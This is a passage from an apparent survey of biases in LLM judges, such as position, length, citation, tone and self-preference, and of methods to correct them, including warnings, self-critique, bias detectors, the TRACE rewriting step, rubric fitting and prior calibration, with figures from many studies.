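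Reasoning before judging can reduce the need for a correction. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, asked Llama-3.1-8B to reason before judging MT-Bench pairs. Its consistency rate rose from 25.2% to 68.2% and its accuracy from 59.6% to 68.7%. They then trained the model to give the same verdict in both orders. This worked better still, but it changes the judge's weights. CalibraEval sometimes lowered consistency in their tests. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) also found that reasoning made judges more robust to position bias, and *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found no position bias in any of the 2026 LLM judges it tested.

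Results differ on harder material. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to choose between a research design and a version with a planted flaw. They often chose correctly in only one of the two orders, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the most visible position effects. When Opus was right in only one order, its explanation in that order identified the flaw 92% of the time, so it was not simply guessing. The order also changed how long several models reasoned and how confident they said they were.

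Some reasoning judges are sensitive to order but don't consistently favor either position, so there is no constant bias to subtract. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) had models decide legal disputes and then swapped the order of the parties. GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning reversed 17.2% of its decisions, yet Party 1 won 50.9% of the time, not significantly different from half. GPT-5-nano reversed 57.8% with minimal reasoning and 31.0% with medium reasoning, again with no significant lean toward either side. A single threshold can't correct order effects that run in both directions, but judging each case in both orders can reveal them.

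## Telling the judge to ignore irrelevant features

The corrections described so far mainly remove a judge's preferences for a position or label and leave its preferences for length, tone or citations in place. A prompt can describe one of these features and tell the judge to ignore it. A general instruction to avoid bias is not enough, since it made most of the judges in the CalibraEval tests less consistent.

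### Warnings and self-critique

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods that need no training. The first adds a warning that names and describes the bias. For authority bias, the warning tells the judge that citations and academic jargon do not make an answer more correct, and that a casual answer may still be right. The second, self-critique, uses two more prompts after the judge gives its verdict. One asks the judge whether the named bias influenced the verdict, and the next asks it to reconsider in light of that analysis.

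The researchers tested seven biases on 500 items each. For authority bias, a language model added fabricated citations to the wrong answers and made the right ones sound casual. For confidence bias, the wrong answers sounded certain and the right ones hesitant. For formatting bias, the wrong math solutions had a textbook layout and the right ones were in plain text. The other tests covered position, length, bandwagon bias (a preference for the answer that the prompt describes as popular) and sentiment bias (a preference for cheerful wording).

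Each cell lists the results for the standard prompt, the warning and the self-critique, in that order. The figures are accuracy in percent, except for position, where they are consistency rates.

| Bias | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 94.0 / 95.2 / 98.6 | 95.0 / 94.4 / 95.8 | 76.4 / 75.4 / 91.6 |
| Position | 87.4 / 85.6 / 91.8 | 80.0 / 83.9 / 78.2 | 83.7 / 86.4 / 87.8 |
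| Bandwagon | 95.4 / 96.8 / 97.4 | 88.4 / 89.0 / 92.8 | 90.2 / 95.8 / 96.2 |
| Sentiment | 86.4 / 90.8 / 89.8 | 86.2 / 86.0 / 89.4 | 78.9 / 81.2 / 82.5 |
| Authority | 78.8 / 90.6 / 84.4 | 71.2 / 82.8 / 82.4 | 51.0 / 74.8 / 65.6 |
| Confidence | 99.0 / 99.0 / 99.4 | 92.4 / 96.0 / 96.2 | 92.8 / 96.4 / 96.2 |
| Formatting | 97.6 / 96.8 / 98.4 | 95.2 / 94.6 / 97.2 | 91.2 / 90.8 / 95.6 |

Self-critique improved all 21 results except position with gpt-oss-120b. The warning improved 13 and lowered seven by at most 1.8 points each. The formatting warning slightly lowered accuracy for all three judges. Part of the gain from self-critique may come from extra reasoning, because the standard prompt forbids an explanation and the critique prompt asks for a step-by-step explanation.

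The warning worked best on authority bias. It corrected 62 of the 106 items that Claude Opus 4.6 got wrong with the standard prompt, while self-critique corrected only 28. One question asked what link Wakefield's *Lancet* paper on autism had confirmed. The right answer hesitantly denied any link between the vaccine and autism, while the wrong one cited the paper as having documented a link. Claude's critique noted that the paper was fraudulent but still concluded that choosing the wrong answer was unbiased because it addressed the question more directly.

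In all of these tests except the one for position bias, the answer with the misleading feature is always wrong, so a judge can gain accuracy by reversing its bias instead of removing it. For example, a judge that always rejected the answer with citations would score 100% on the authority bias test. A fair test would also include pairs in which the right answer has the citations.

### Naming a bias requires knowing about it

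A user can only warn the judge about biases that someone has already identified, so Yin and colleagues also tried a generic critique, in which they asked Claude Opus 4.6 whether "any systematic bias" had affected its verdict. They concluded that this was nearly as effective as naming the bias, which is true for position and sentiment, where the generic critique did slightly better, but not for length or authority. It raised accuracy on the length test by only 0.8 points, compared with 4.6 for the specific critique, and on the authority test by 2.0 points, compared with 5.6. Listing all seven biases without saying which one applied achieved most of the specific critique's gain on length and all of it on authority, but the list still has to contain the right bias.

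Whether a specific warning works better than a generic one can also depend on the task. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested both on five judges, using prompts with a false claim about which answer was popular. On a set of human preferences, average accuracy was 47% without a warning, 57% with a generic request to check for bias and 66% with a specific warning. On chemistry questions, the generic request raised accuracy from 50% to 58%, while the specific warning lowered it to 48%.

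Another option is to search for unknown biases automatically. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) used a larger model to rewrite wrong answers so that they exploited biases already on a list. When a rewritten answer fooled a judge, the larger model read the judge's explanation and proposed new biases to add. A proposed bias stayed on the list if rewriting JudgeBench's wrong answers to exploit it raised the judge's error rate.

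Starting from seven known biases, the search found between 14 and 48 more for each of seven open models, including preferences for novel information and for answers that exactly match the source text. The rewritten answers raised error rates by 6.9 points on average. But Lai and colleagues accepted any increase in errors, however small, as evidence of a bias, so some of these biases may be due to chance.

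### A separate bias detector

In *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (2025), Yang, Bao and colleagues trained a second model to check the judge's verdicts. This detector reads the question, the answers and the verdict, then writes an analysis and decides whether the verdict is biased. If it finds bias, the judge reads the analysis and decides again. This repeats until the detector finds no bias or the process reaches a set number of rounds. The method does not change the judge's weights, so it also works with closed models.

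The researchers built each test item in a neutral version and a misleading version. They called a verdict biased if the judge was right on the neutral version and wrong on the misleading one. For length bias, the neutral version paired a correct math solution with a wrong one of similar length, and the misleading version cut the correct solution down to its final number. A larger model wrote an explanation of whether each verdict was biased, and the researchers trained the detector on about 1,670 explanations that reached the right conclusion.

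The tests covered four biases and eight judges. An 8-billion-parameter detector raised the judges' average accuracy by 37.2 points on length bias, 9.9 on bandwagon bias and 8.5 on sentiment bias. For GPT-4o, the gain on length looks like a real reduction in bias. GPT-4o alone was right on 92% of the neutral pairs and 72% of the misleading ones, and the detector raised its accuracy on the misleading pairs to 91%.

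Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose much more than removing its bias could explain. It was right on only 47% of the neutral pairs, but the detector raised its accuracy on the misleading ones from 20% to 92%. The detector probably helped by solving the problems, since its analyses often include worked math. These solutions aren't always right. It once calculated that a sleepwalker had slept for 498 minutes, when the correct answer was 452, but it still flagged the verdict as biased, and the judge switched to the right answer.

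For position bias, the detector improved consistency much more than accuracy. Yang and colleagues count a pair as consistent only if the judge is right in both orders. The share of consistent pairs rose by an average of 7.2 points, while accuracy rose by only 0.8. These figures imply that, for every 100 pairs, the judge was right in both orders on about seven more, but wrong in both on between five and six more.

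The detector also raises false alarms. On a test set where half of the verdicts were biased, 84% of its alarms were correct. In the bandwagon test, only about 12.5% of the judges' verdicts were biased, so with the same error rates about 44% of the alarms would be correct. The judge can still reject a false alarm.

A detector can also learn a shortcut from one-sided data. A version trained on labels without explanations did well on the original test, but its accuracy fell to zero on pairs in which the longer answer was always right. The version trained on explanations remained accurate.

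The gains were smaller on JudgeBench and on LLMBar, another existing benchmark, where the 8-billion-parameter detector added an average of 1.0 to 2.1 points and a 14-billion-parameter version added 4.6 to 11.1. When Yin and colleagues tried the smaller detector with three newer judges, it lowered the position consistency of all of them, and Gemma's fell from 83.7% to 60.4%. It also lowered five of nine results on authority, confidence and formatting bias, which its training did not cover.

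Still, the detector did much better than a simple warning with Llama-3.1-70B as the judge. On the length test, telling the judge that length should not matter raised its accuracy only from 56.2% to 57.6%, while the detector raised it to 94.0%. In the newer tests, warnings about length helped Claude Opus 4.6 slightly and made the other two judges slightly worse.

### Scoring criteria fitted to human labels

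An earlier method changes the judge's instructions without anyone having to name a bias. AutoCalibrate, from Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator*, starts with a set of texts that people have scored. GPT-4 reads samples of these texts and drafts criteria that could explain the scores. It then scores the whole set with each draft, and AutoCalibrate keeps the drafts whose scores correlate best with the human ones. GPT-4 revises these using examples where its scores and the human scores strongly disagreed. The final criteria are:

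C* = the C with the highest correlation between the judge's scores under C and the human scores

In one revision, GPT-4 added that a fluent summary should have the right format and not be a list of bullet points. This raised the rank correlation from 0.62 to 0.64. Across four measures of quality on News Room, AutoCalibrate raised GPT-4's average correlation from 0.58 to 0.64, or to 0.61 without the revision step. On SummEval, it raised the average from 0.49 to 0.53.

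These gains are in agreement with people, not just in consistency. But the comparison prompt had no scoring criteria, so any sensible criteria might have produced part of the gain. The method also copies any bias in the human labels, such as a preference for long summaries.

### When stricter prompts produce ties

A judge that is allowed to call ties can become too cautious when warned to ignore irrelevant features. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, studied this with TraceJudgeBench, a set of matched pairs in which only one answer displays citations. Citations can have a large effect. When both answers had the same content, GPT-5.5 preferred the one with citations 85.8% of the time on general questions, compared with 50.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 47.2% for DeepSeek V4-Flash.

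Length does not explain this preference, because the judges almost always preferred the shorter answer when the researchers added filler text instead of citations. GPT-5.5 chose the cited answer 58.8% of the time even when the citations only named sources and quoted no evidence.

The meaning of a tie depends on the pair:

- If both answers have the same content, a tie is correct. The strict prompt produced ties on 99.8% to 100% of these pairs.
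- If the plain answer is only slightly more specific, a tie is reasonable. Both annotators preferred the plain answer on only one of 100 such pairs, and at least one called a tie on 96.
- If the cited answer leaves out a necessary step, a tie hides a real difference. Both annotators preferred the plain answer on 91 of 100 such pairs and called the other nine ties.

For example, one question asks where the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled. Both answers correctly give Coahuila, Mexico, and describe the Mascogos, a group living there. Only the plain answer includes the evidence that connects the Mascogos to the Black Seminoles. When a judge can no longer tell such answers apart, the researchers call it a loss of resolution.

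They tested five prompts of increasing strictness. The table gives the percentage of ties for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash, in that order.

| Prompt | Instruction | Ties on slight differences | Ties on real differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Choose the better answer overall | 32.2 / 51.5 / 70.0 | 0 / 0 / 0.5 |
| 1 | Do not prefer an answer merely because it looks cited | 78.5 / 80.5 / 97.5 | 0 / 2.5 / 3.0 |
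| 2 | Ignore citation format, source labels, length and polish unless they affect correctness or add necessary information | 99.5 / 93.0 / 98.0 | 1.0 / 9.0 / 17.0 |
| 3 | Judge correctness first, then use the completeness of the support or reasoning to separate equally correct answers | 99.0 / 98.5 / 99.0 | 1.0 / 28.5 / 21.0 |
| 4 | Call a tie if the final answers are equally correct, even if their support or reasoning differs | 100 / 100 / 99.5 | 98.0 / 89.0 / 85.0 |

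With prompt 0, GPT-5.5 chose the cited answer, which the researchers had written to be weaker, on 50.5% of the pairs with slight differences. The mildest warning, prompt 1, cut this rate to 0% for all three judges. The stricter prompts could not lower that rate further, but they brought the share of ties closer to the human share.

With prompt 0, the judges already chose the better answer in 99.5% to 100% of pairs with real differences. The stricter prompts could therefore do little except replace correct verdicts with ties.

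The result for prompt 4 follows almost directly from its wording, which tells the judge to disregard the difference being tested. Zhao and colleagues use this prompt only as a stress test. Prompt 3 is better evidence of a problem, because it explicitly allows the judge to pick a winner based on more complete support, yet Claude and DeepSeek still called many ties. Gemma-3-12B, an open model, went from 3.0% ties with prompt 2 to 57.0% with prompt 3. GPT-5.5 called only 1.0% ties, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the judge.

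These ties rarely matched the human ones. With prompt 3, Claude called a tie on 42 of the 100 pairs, and people also called a tie on about five of those. Choosing 42 pairs at random would have matched about four of the human ties.

With prompt 4, GPT-5.5 behaved much like the judge that always answers "tie". It chose the better answer only 2% of the time, and people called ties on nine of the 100 pairs, so its agreement with people was at most about 11%, compared with 91% for prompt 0.

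The researchers found a similar loss on 50 pairs of answers to financial questions, where the weaker answer skipped a step in the calculation. With prompt 3, DeepSeek chose the better answer only 46% of the time. Claude still chose it 94% of the time, and 91% with a paraphrase of the prompt. But when another version of the prompt required a tie whenever the final answers matched, Claude called a tie every time.

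### Removing the citations first

The researchers also tested a remedy called TRACE, which needs two calls to the judge. The first call rewrites both answers as records with fixed fields for the final answer, supporting facts, reasoning links, missing support, unsupported claims and remaining uncertainty. The records leave out source titles, citation marks and document labels. The second call compares the two records without showing the judge the original answers.

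With TRACE, the three commercial judges and two open ones chose the better answer on 96.5% to 100% of the pairs with real differences and called a tie on every pair with the same content. When one answer was clearly wrong, they chose the correct one 93.0% to 98.0% of the time. An earlier version of TRACE that kept only what mattered for correctness could lose the differences in support.

TRACE can change the ranking of whole systems. One experiment compared two versions of a question-answering system that differed only in whether they displayed citations. GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations in 371 of 400 direct comparisons and called the other 29 ties. With TRACE, it called all 400 ties.

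The high recovery rate may overstate how well TRACE would work elsewhere, because its records have a field for missing support, the flaw that the researchers planted in the weaker answers. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the first call may already do part of the judging. TRACE also costs 5.3 to 5.9 times as much as a single call, and the mildest warning did about as well on the pairs with real differences (96.5% to 100% correct). The paper does not report how that warning performs on pairs with the same content, where the preference for citations was strongest.

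### When citations are part of quality

Whether a judge should ignore citations depends on what the user wants to measure. For example, one TraceJudgeBench question asks whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. If the user only wants to know whether the answer is correct, a list of sources should not affect the verdict. But if the user is testing a research assistant whose answers people need to check, an answer without sources is worse. Even then, the judge should check that the sources exist and support the claims, since the authority test showed that fabricated citations can make a wrong answer win.

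The relevance of length and formatting also depends on the task. Extra detail may be padding in a short factual answer but necessary in a tutorial, and a numbered list can make instructions easier to follow. An answer's slot is irrelevant in every task, so a user can correct for it without deciding what counts as quality, whereas a warning about citations or length requires that decision. TRACE requires it too, because it keeps the evidence but removes the source labels, which would make it unsuitable for testing whether readers can trace a claim to its source.

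## Which biases remain when corrections are compared

The studies described so far mostly tested one correction at a time, each with its own judges and data. Soumik (2026) compared nine strategies under the same conditions in *Judging the Judges*, a different paper from the one by Shi and colleagues with the same main title. The five judges, from four providers, were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B. The tests ran from April to June 2025, so all five are now several generations old.

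The strategies were:

- a minimal prompt that asks for a verdict and a reason (the baseline)
- judging in both orders and calling a tie if the verdicts disagree
- a rubric on which the judge scores accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning from 1 to 5
- an instruction to analyze the answers step by step before giving a verdict
- a combined prompt with the rubric and the step-by-step analysis, run in both orders with the same tie rule
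- a majority vote over three runs of one judge at different temperatures
- a panel of judges from different model families
- a reference answer to guide the judge
- a fuller combination of these methods

The main results cover the first five.

### How large the biases were

To measure each bias, Soumik built pairs in which neither answer is better, so that an unbiased judge should call a tie. The score is:

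bias = share of verdicts for the answer with the feature − share for the other answer

For position bias, the two answers are identical and the feature is being in the first slot. For style bias, each of 50 answers is written in both markdown (headings, bullet points and bold text) and plain prose, and the judge compares each pair in both orders. For length bias, a language model expanded short answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding facts. In 16 of the 50 length pairs, the expansion was shorter than the original, so the longer answer in those pairs is the unpadded original.

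Position bias was at most 0.04 for every judge. The other scores, with the baseline prompt, were:

| Judge | Style (positive favors markdown) | Length (positive favors the longer answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

With 50 pairs, a length score has a standard error of up to 1/√50, or 0.14, so the two negative values could be due to chance. But Claude clearly differs from Llama. All five judges could recognize when length was useful. They chose a complete answer over the same answer cut to about 40% of its length in 88% to 100% of cases.

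Style bias depended on the topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose the markdown version of every math answer. For creative writing, Claude showed no preference and GPT-4o favored prose (−0.45).

The position test probably understates the effect of order because it uses identical answers, for which a tie is the obvious verdict. On 400 real pairs from MT-Bench, requiring the same verdict in both orders raised GPT-4o's ties from 4% to 21% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3% to 14%. Both judges changed many verdicts when the answers were swapped, even though they showed almost no preference for either position when the answers were identical.

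### Gains on MT-Bench

The table shows human agreement on the same 400 pairs, with ties counted as a third label.

| Judge | Baseline | Both orders | Rubric | Step by step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
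| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |

Five of the 20 differences from the baseline were statistically significant. The combined strategy added 11.5 points for Claude, 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4.5 for Llama. Step-by-step analysis added about 7 points for Claude, and judging in both orders added 4.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. (The paper says in some places that three of these survive a correction for multiple comparisons, and in others that two do. Three survive in its regression analysis and two in a simpler paired test.)

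Judging each pair in both orders can change a verdict from a winner to a tie, but never from one winner to the other. Apart from random variation between runs, it can therefore increase agreement with people only on the 24% of pairs that people called ties. Step-by-step analysis cut the number of ties Claude gave from 98 to 14, so Claude's gain in agreement must have come from picking the same winners as people more often.

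Agreement could improve without bias falling. The combined strategy helped Claude most, yet Claude's style bias rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its length score went from −0.12 to +0.14. The length score rose for four of the five judges under this strategy, and Llama's reached 0.56. Step-by-step analysis alone reduced style bias to 0.49 for Claude and 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but most of the preference remained.

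### Why swapping hurts on adversarial pairs

Soumik also used 200 pairs from LLMBar, in which one answer is clearly better and the other has superficially attractive distractions.

| Judge | Baseline | Both orders | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | 76.0% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 78.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0% | 70.0% | 87.0% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 66.5% | 60.0% | 70.5% |
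| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 62.3% | 76.4% |

Judging in both orders lowered every judge's accuracy, and the losses for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama and GPT-4o were significant. Soumik attributes the losses to the rule that records a tie when the two orders disagree. Every LLMBar pair has a right answer, so a tie is always wrong, even if one of the two verdicts was right.

GPT-4o was right on 73.4% of pairs in the original order and on 62.3% in both orders. If it never called ties itself and was equally accurate in the reversed order, it contradicted itself on about 22% of pairs, and its original verdict was right on half of those. The rule would then have withdrawn about 11 right verdicts and 11 wrong ones per 100 pairs, but only withdrawing the right ones affects the score. GPT-4o's accuracy on the pairs where it still named a winner would be about 80%.

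The loss therefore matters to a user who needs a winner on every pair, but the judge is no worse at telling the answers apart. Averaging scores or probabilities from the two orders would avoid most of the ties.

### Twelve biases and a known winner

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* measures how often a bias makes the worse answer win, which cannot be measured with pairs of equally good answers. It uses JudgeBiasBench, which starts from human-labelled pairs and adds something that favors the worse answer. For the seven biases about wording, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers, removing the favored feature from the better one and adding it to the worse one. The other tests change the prompt, the order of the answers or a statement of identity.

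Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged the rewritten pairs and those with identity statements, and the researchers kept only the pairs where its judgment still matched the human one. This removes pairs where the rewriting changed which answer was better. It may also remove the pairs with the most misleading features, because those features could have caused Gemini to misjudge them too.

The table gives the share of originally right verdicts that became wrong, in percent, for the three prompted judges with the lowest overall rates.

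| Bias | What was added | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | The worse answer is longer | 11.2 | 22.5 | 30.5 |
| Authority | It refers to authorities | 3.1 | 10.6 | 5.6 |
| Beauty | It has attractive formatting | 22.1 | 17.6 | 13.7 |
| Assertiveness | It sounds certain | 5.9 | 11.6 | 10.3 |
| Sycophancy | It agrees with or flatters the user | 8.1 | 9.2 | 14.8 |
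| Sentiment | It has an emotional tone | 5.5 | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| Concreteness | It has specific figures or technical terms | 1.7 | 10.0 | 5.6 |
| Bandwagon | The prompt says most people prefer it | 19.5 | 15.1 | 8.8 |
| Superficial reflection | It comes second, after a phrase that suggests reconsidering | 11.9 | 11.4 | 8.5 |
| Position | It moves to the first slot | 9.6 | 7.9 | 9.1 |
| Gender | The better answer states a gender | 10.3 | 8.9 | 18.9 |
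| Race | The better answer states a race | 12.7 | 13.7 | 25.5 |
| All | | 10.2 | 11.8 | 12.3 |

These rates overstate the loss of accuracy because they ignore changes in the other direction. Claude went from right to wrong on 384 items but from wrong to right on 291, a net loss of 93 out of 4,504, or 2.1 percentage points. The net loss was 4.5 points for o4-mini and 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1. Some of the changed verdicts were probably close calls.

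All three models came out between January and April 2025, so they are even older than most of Soumik's judges.

### What newer judges still get wrong

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* tested five judges from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. The researchers sent each original prompt twice to measure how often verdicts changed by chance. They then subtracted that share from the share of verdicts that changed when they added a misleading feature. The table gives the remaining changes per 100 verdicts.

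| Change to the pair | GPT-4o (2024) | Judges from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the answers | 21 | 1 to 6 |
| Pad the worse answer | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Pad the better answer | 4 | 10 to 19 |
| Say that most people prefer the worse answer | 3 | 1 to 6 |
| Rewrite one answer in an emotional tone | 30 | 29 to 38 |
| Add an invented citation to the better answer | 14 | 26 to 35 |

Position bias has nearly disappeared in these judges, but they now penalize padding, despite an instruction in the prompt to ignore length. JudgeBiasBench would not detect this penalty because, like the tests by Yin and colleagues, it adds length and most other features only to the worse answer.

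The results for tone are harder to interpret. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, and the rewriting may also have made them less clear. No one collected human verdicts on the rewritten pairs, so it is unknown whether people would also have preferred the other answer.

### Self-preference

Soumik also built pairs to test self-preference, but the paper does not give a score for each judge. The models wrote the answers independently, so one answer may be better than the other. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, controlled for answer quality by keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge.

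They had eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answer 620 clinical questions from US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without names and in a random order drawn separately for each judge. The measure is:

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer

Rank 1 is the best, so a positive value means the model placed its own answer higher than the other judges did. The average was 1.22 places (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26), and all eight models had positive values. Adjusting for each answer's place in the list did not change the result. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest value, 2.94. Its published win rate implies that it ranked its own answers about 1.7 on average, compared with 4.7 from the other judges.

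The measure overstates self-promotion because each of the other judges also moves its own answer up, which pushes the rest down. If every model promotes itself by x places, the formula gives x + x/7, so 1.22 corresponds to a shift of about 1.07. The measure also caps the values of strong models. The other judges ranked Claude Opus 5 at about 2.0, so its value of 0.97 is close to the highest it could get.

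Judges seem to favor their own answers because of something in the text, since self-preference did not depend on seeing who wrote the answer. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names, self-preference fell by only 0.09 places. With the scoring criteria removed, it was still 1.26 places.

Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so it is unclear whose rankings are more accurate. A model may use the same standard to write answers and to judge them, and physicians could share that standard.

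*Who Judges Matters* examined a related preference, for answers from the judge's own model family. Four families of open models judged pairs in both orders, and no model judged its own answers. A family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 points more support from the judge in that family than from the other judges. On a subset with human verdicts, controlling for those verdicts did not reduce the effect. Familiarity may explain part of it. Judges assigned text from their own family about twice the probability per token, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

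### When a preference is not an error

A bias score counts any preference for a feature as a fault, but people also prefer some styles and lengths. To check whether the markdown preference was a bias, Soumik and a volunteer each judged 30 of the style pairs. They chose markdown in an average of 17 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it in 29, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 27, Claude in 25, Llama in 22 and GPT-4o in 16. Llama chose prose only once and called most of its other pairs ties, so its preference for markdown is stronger than its count shows. GPT-4o chose markdown about as often as the two people did, so its small bias may not need correcting.

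Two people are too few to settle how much readers like formatting, and a larger study suggests the opposite. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs of answers for each feature. People and reward models (models trained to score answers) preferred answers with lists about equally often, and they disagreed on only about 15% of these pairs. But LLM judges chose the more sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

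Judges' length bias also looks smaller when compared with people's. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compares spoken dialogue systems, the judges' length bias was 17.3 points and people's was 12.9, so 4.4 points were specific to the judges. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini favored longer answers 11.3 points more than people did, while Qwen2.5-7B favored them 1.9 points less. A correction that removed all preference for length would move Qwen further from human judgment.

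Comparing an LLM judge with people sometimes makes its bias clearer. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories by reasoning models with stories by other models. An LLM judge preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs, while people preferred it 55.2% of the time.

*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) argues that corrections should be made relative to human preferences if the goal is to match people. If the goal is factual accuracy, human preferences are a poor guide, and the test needs pairs with a known right answer.

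Correcting a bias toward zero can make a model agree less with people, even as its bias score falls. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models to stop favoring features such as vagueness and lists. This brought the models closer to human preferences on vague answers. But on lists, where the models had already matched people, disagreement with the human majority rose from 12.6% to 17.3%.

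## What a judge's outputs alone cannot reveal

A judge's probability for an answer combines everything that influenced the verdict. Removing the effect of length requires knowing how much length contributed to that probability, which the output alone does not show.

### Two pairs with the same number

Suppose a judge gives answer A a 70% probability on two different pairs. As in the earlier model, the effects of quality and length add in the log-odds, but here the slot has no effect.

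| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of quality | +0.85 | −0.25 |
| Effect of length | 0 | +1.10 |
| Log-odds for A | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Judge's probability for A | 70% | 70% |
| Better answer | A | B |

A correction based only on the 70% must return the same verdict for both pairs, so it gets pair 2 wrong if it returns A and pair 1 wrong if it returns B. This limit applies to batch calibration's single offset, PriDe's prior and CalibraEval's curve. Judging in both orders doesn't remove it.

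Human labels don't remove this limit if the correction still uses only the judge's number. Suppose the judge gives A a 70% chance of being better on 100 pairs, of which 60 resemble pair 1 and 40 resemble pair 2. The labels would show that A is better 60% of the time, so the correction could lower the judge's confidence to 60%. The corrected judge would still pick A every time and be wrong on 40 pairs. *Beyond calibration* (2022) warns against reading a calibrated score as the true probability for each item, because it is only the average over all items with that score. Variation within that average doesn't always reduce accuracy. If A had an 80% chance of being better on some pairs and 55% on the others, A would be the right choice for all of them.

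A correction needs another input, such as the lengths of the answers, to treat the two pairs differently. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* proves that methods using labels and features of the text are similarly limited, because they can miss a bias that the features do not capture.

### Matching the judge's scores to human scores

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Human Judgement*, tested how far a correction can get if it knows how often people give each score. They used Bayes' rule to split a judge's score for a text into two parts:

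P(score | text) ∝ P(text | score) × P(score)

P(score) is the prior, or how often the judge gives each score overall. P(text | score) is the likelihood, which describes the kind of text the judge associates with each score. The researchers interpret the likelihood as the judge's standards.

If the judge and the human raters have the same likelihood and differ only in their priors, multiplying each of the judge's probabilities by a ratio should turn them into the human ones:

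corrected P(score | text) ∝ P(score | text) × (human share of that score / judge's average probability for it)

Suppose people rate 30% of texts low, 40% medium and 30% high, while the judge's average probabilities for those scores are 10%, 30% and 60%. For one text, the judge gives probabilities of 10%, 40% and 50%. The correction changes these to 28%, 49% and 23%, so the most likely score drops from high to medium. Batch calibration also uses the judge's averages, but it assumes that human ratings are split evenly across the three scores instead of measuring the split.

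The researchers applied this to coherence scores on SummEval and on HANNA, a set of 1,056 short stories. The mean absolute error (the average distance from the human score) fell from 1.62 to 1.16 points on HANNA but rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on SummEval. They concluded that the main problem is the likelihood rather than the prior, meaning that the judge's standards differ from people's.

### Does the conclusion follow?

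Correcting the prior removed 28% of the error on HANNA. The remaining error could have several causes, including the correction itself, which can leave a gap between the judge and the raters even when their standards are identical.

Suppose half of all texts are polished and half are rough. For both people and the judge, 80% of good texts and 20% of bad ones are polished. People have a prior of 50% that a text is good, so they give a polished text an 80% chance of being good and a rough one 20%. The judge has a prior of 80%, so it gives them 94% and 50%. These average 72%, which is lower than the judge's prior because the average also depends on the texts being judged. Correcting the scores with 72% as the prior gives 86% and 28%, still above the human figures. Choosing the weights so that the corrected average matches the human average of 50%, as Liusie, Manakul and Gales did for classifiers,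 would give 80% and 20%.

The likelihood also includes everything else the prior leaves out. A judge with the same standards as people but more random variation would still have errors after the correction, as would a judge that favors long texts. Human raters also disagree, especially about stories, and the researchers don't report how much their scores typically differ. The remaining error therefore doesn't show that the judge's standards differ from people's.

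Rank correlations are better evidence, because a judge that shared people's standards but was more generous would put texts in nearly the same order as people do. When GPT-4-turbo scored coherence directly, its rank correlation with human scores was only 0.35 on HANNA and 0.44 on SummEval. Disagreement among the raters lowers these figures but can't fully explain them, because the same model did better when it compared the same texts with each other.

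### Ranking instead of scoring

The researchers built their solution, PAIRS, on pairwise comparisons. They reasoned that developers train language models on human preferences between answers, so a model's standards should be closer to people's when it compares two texts than when it scores one.

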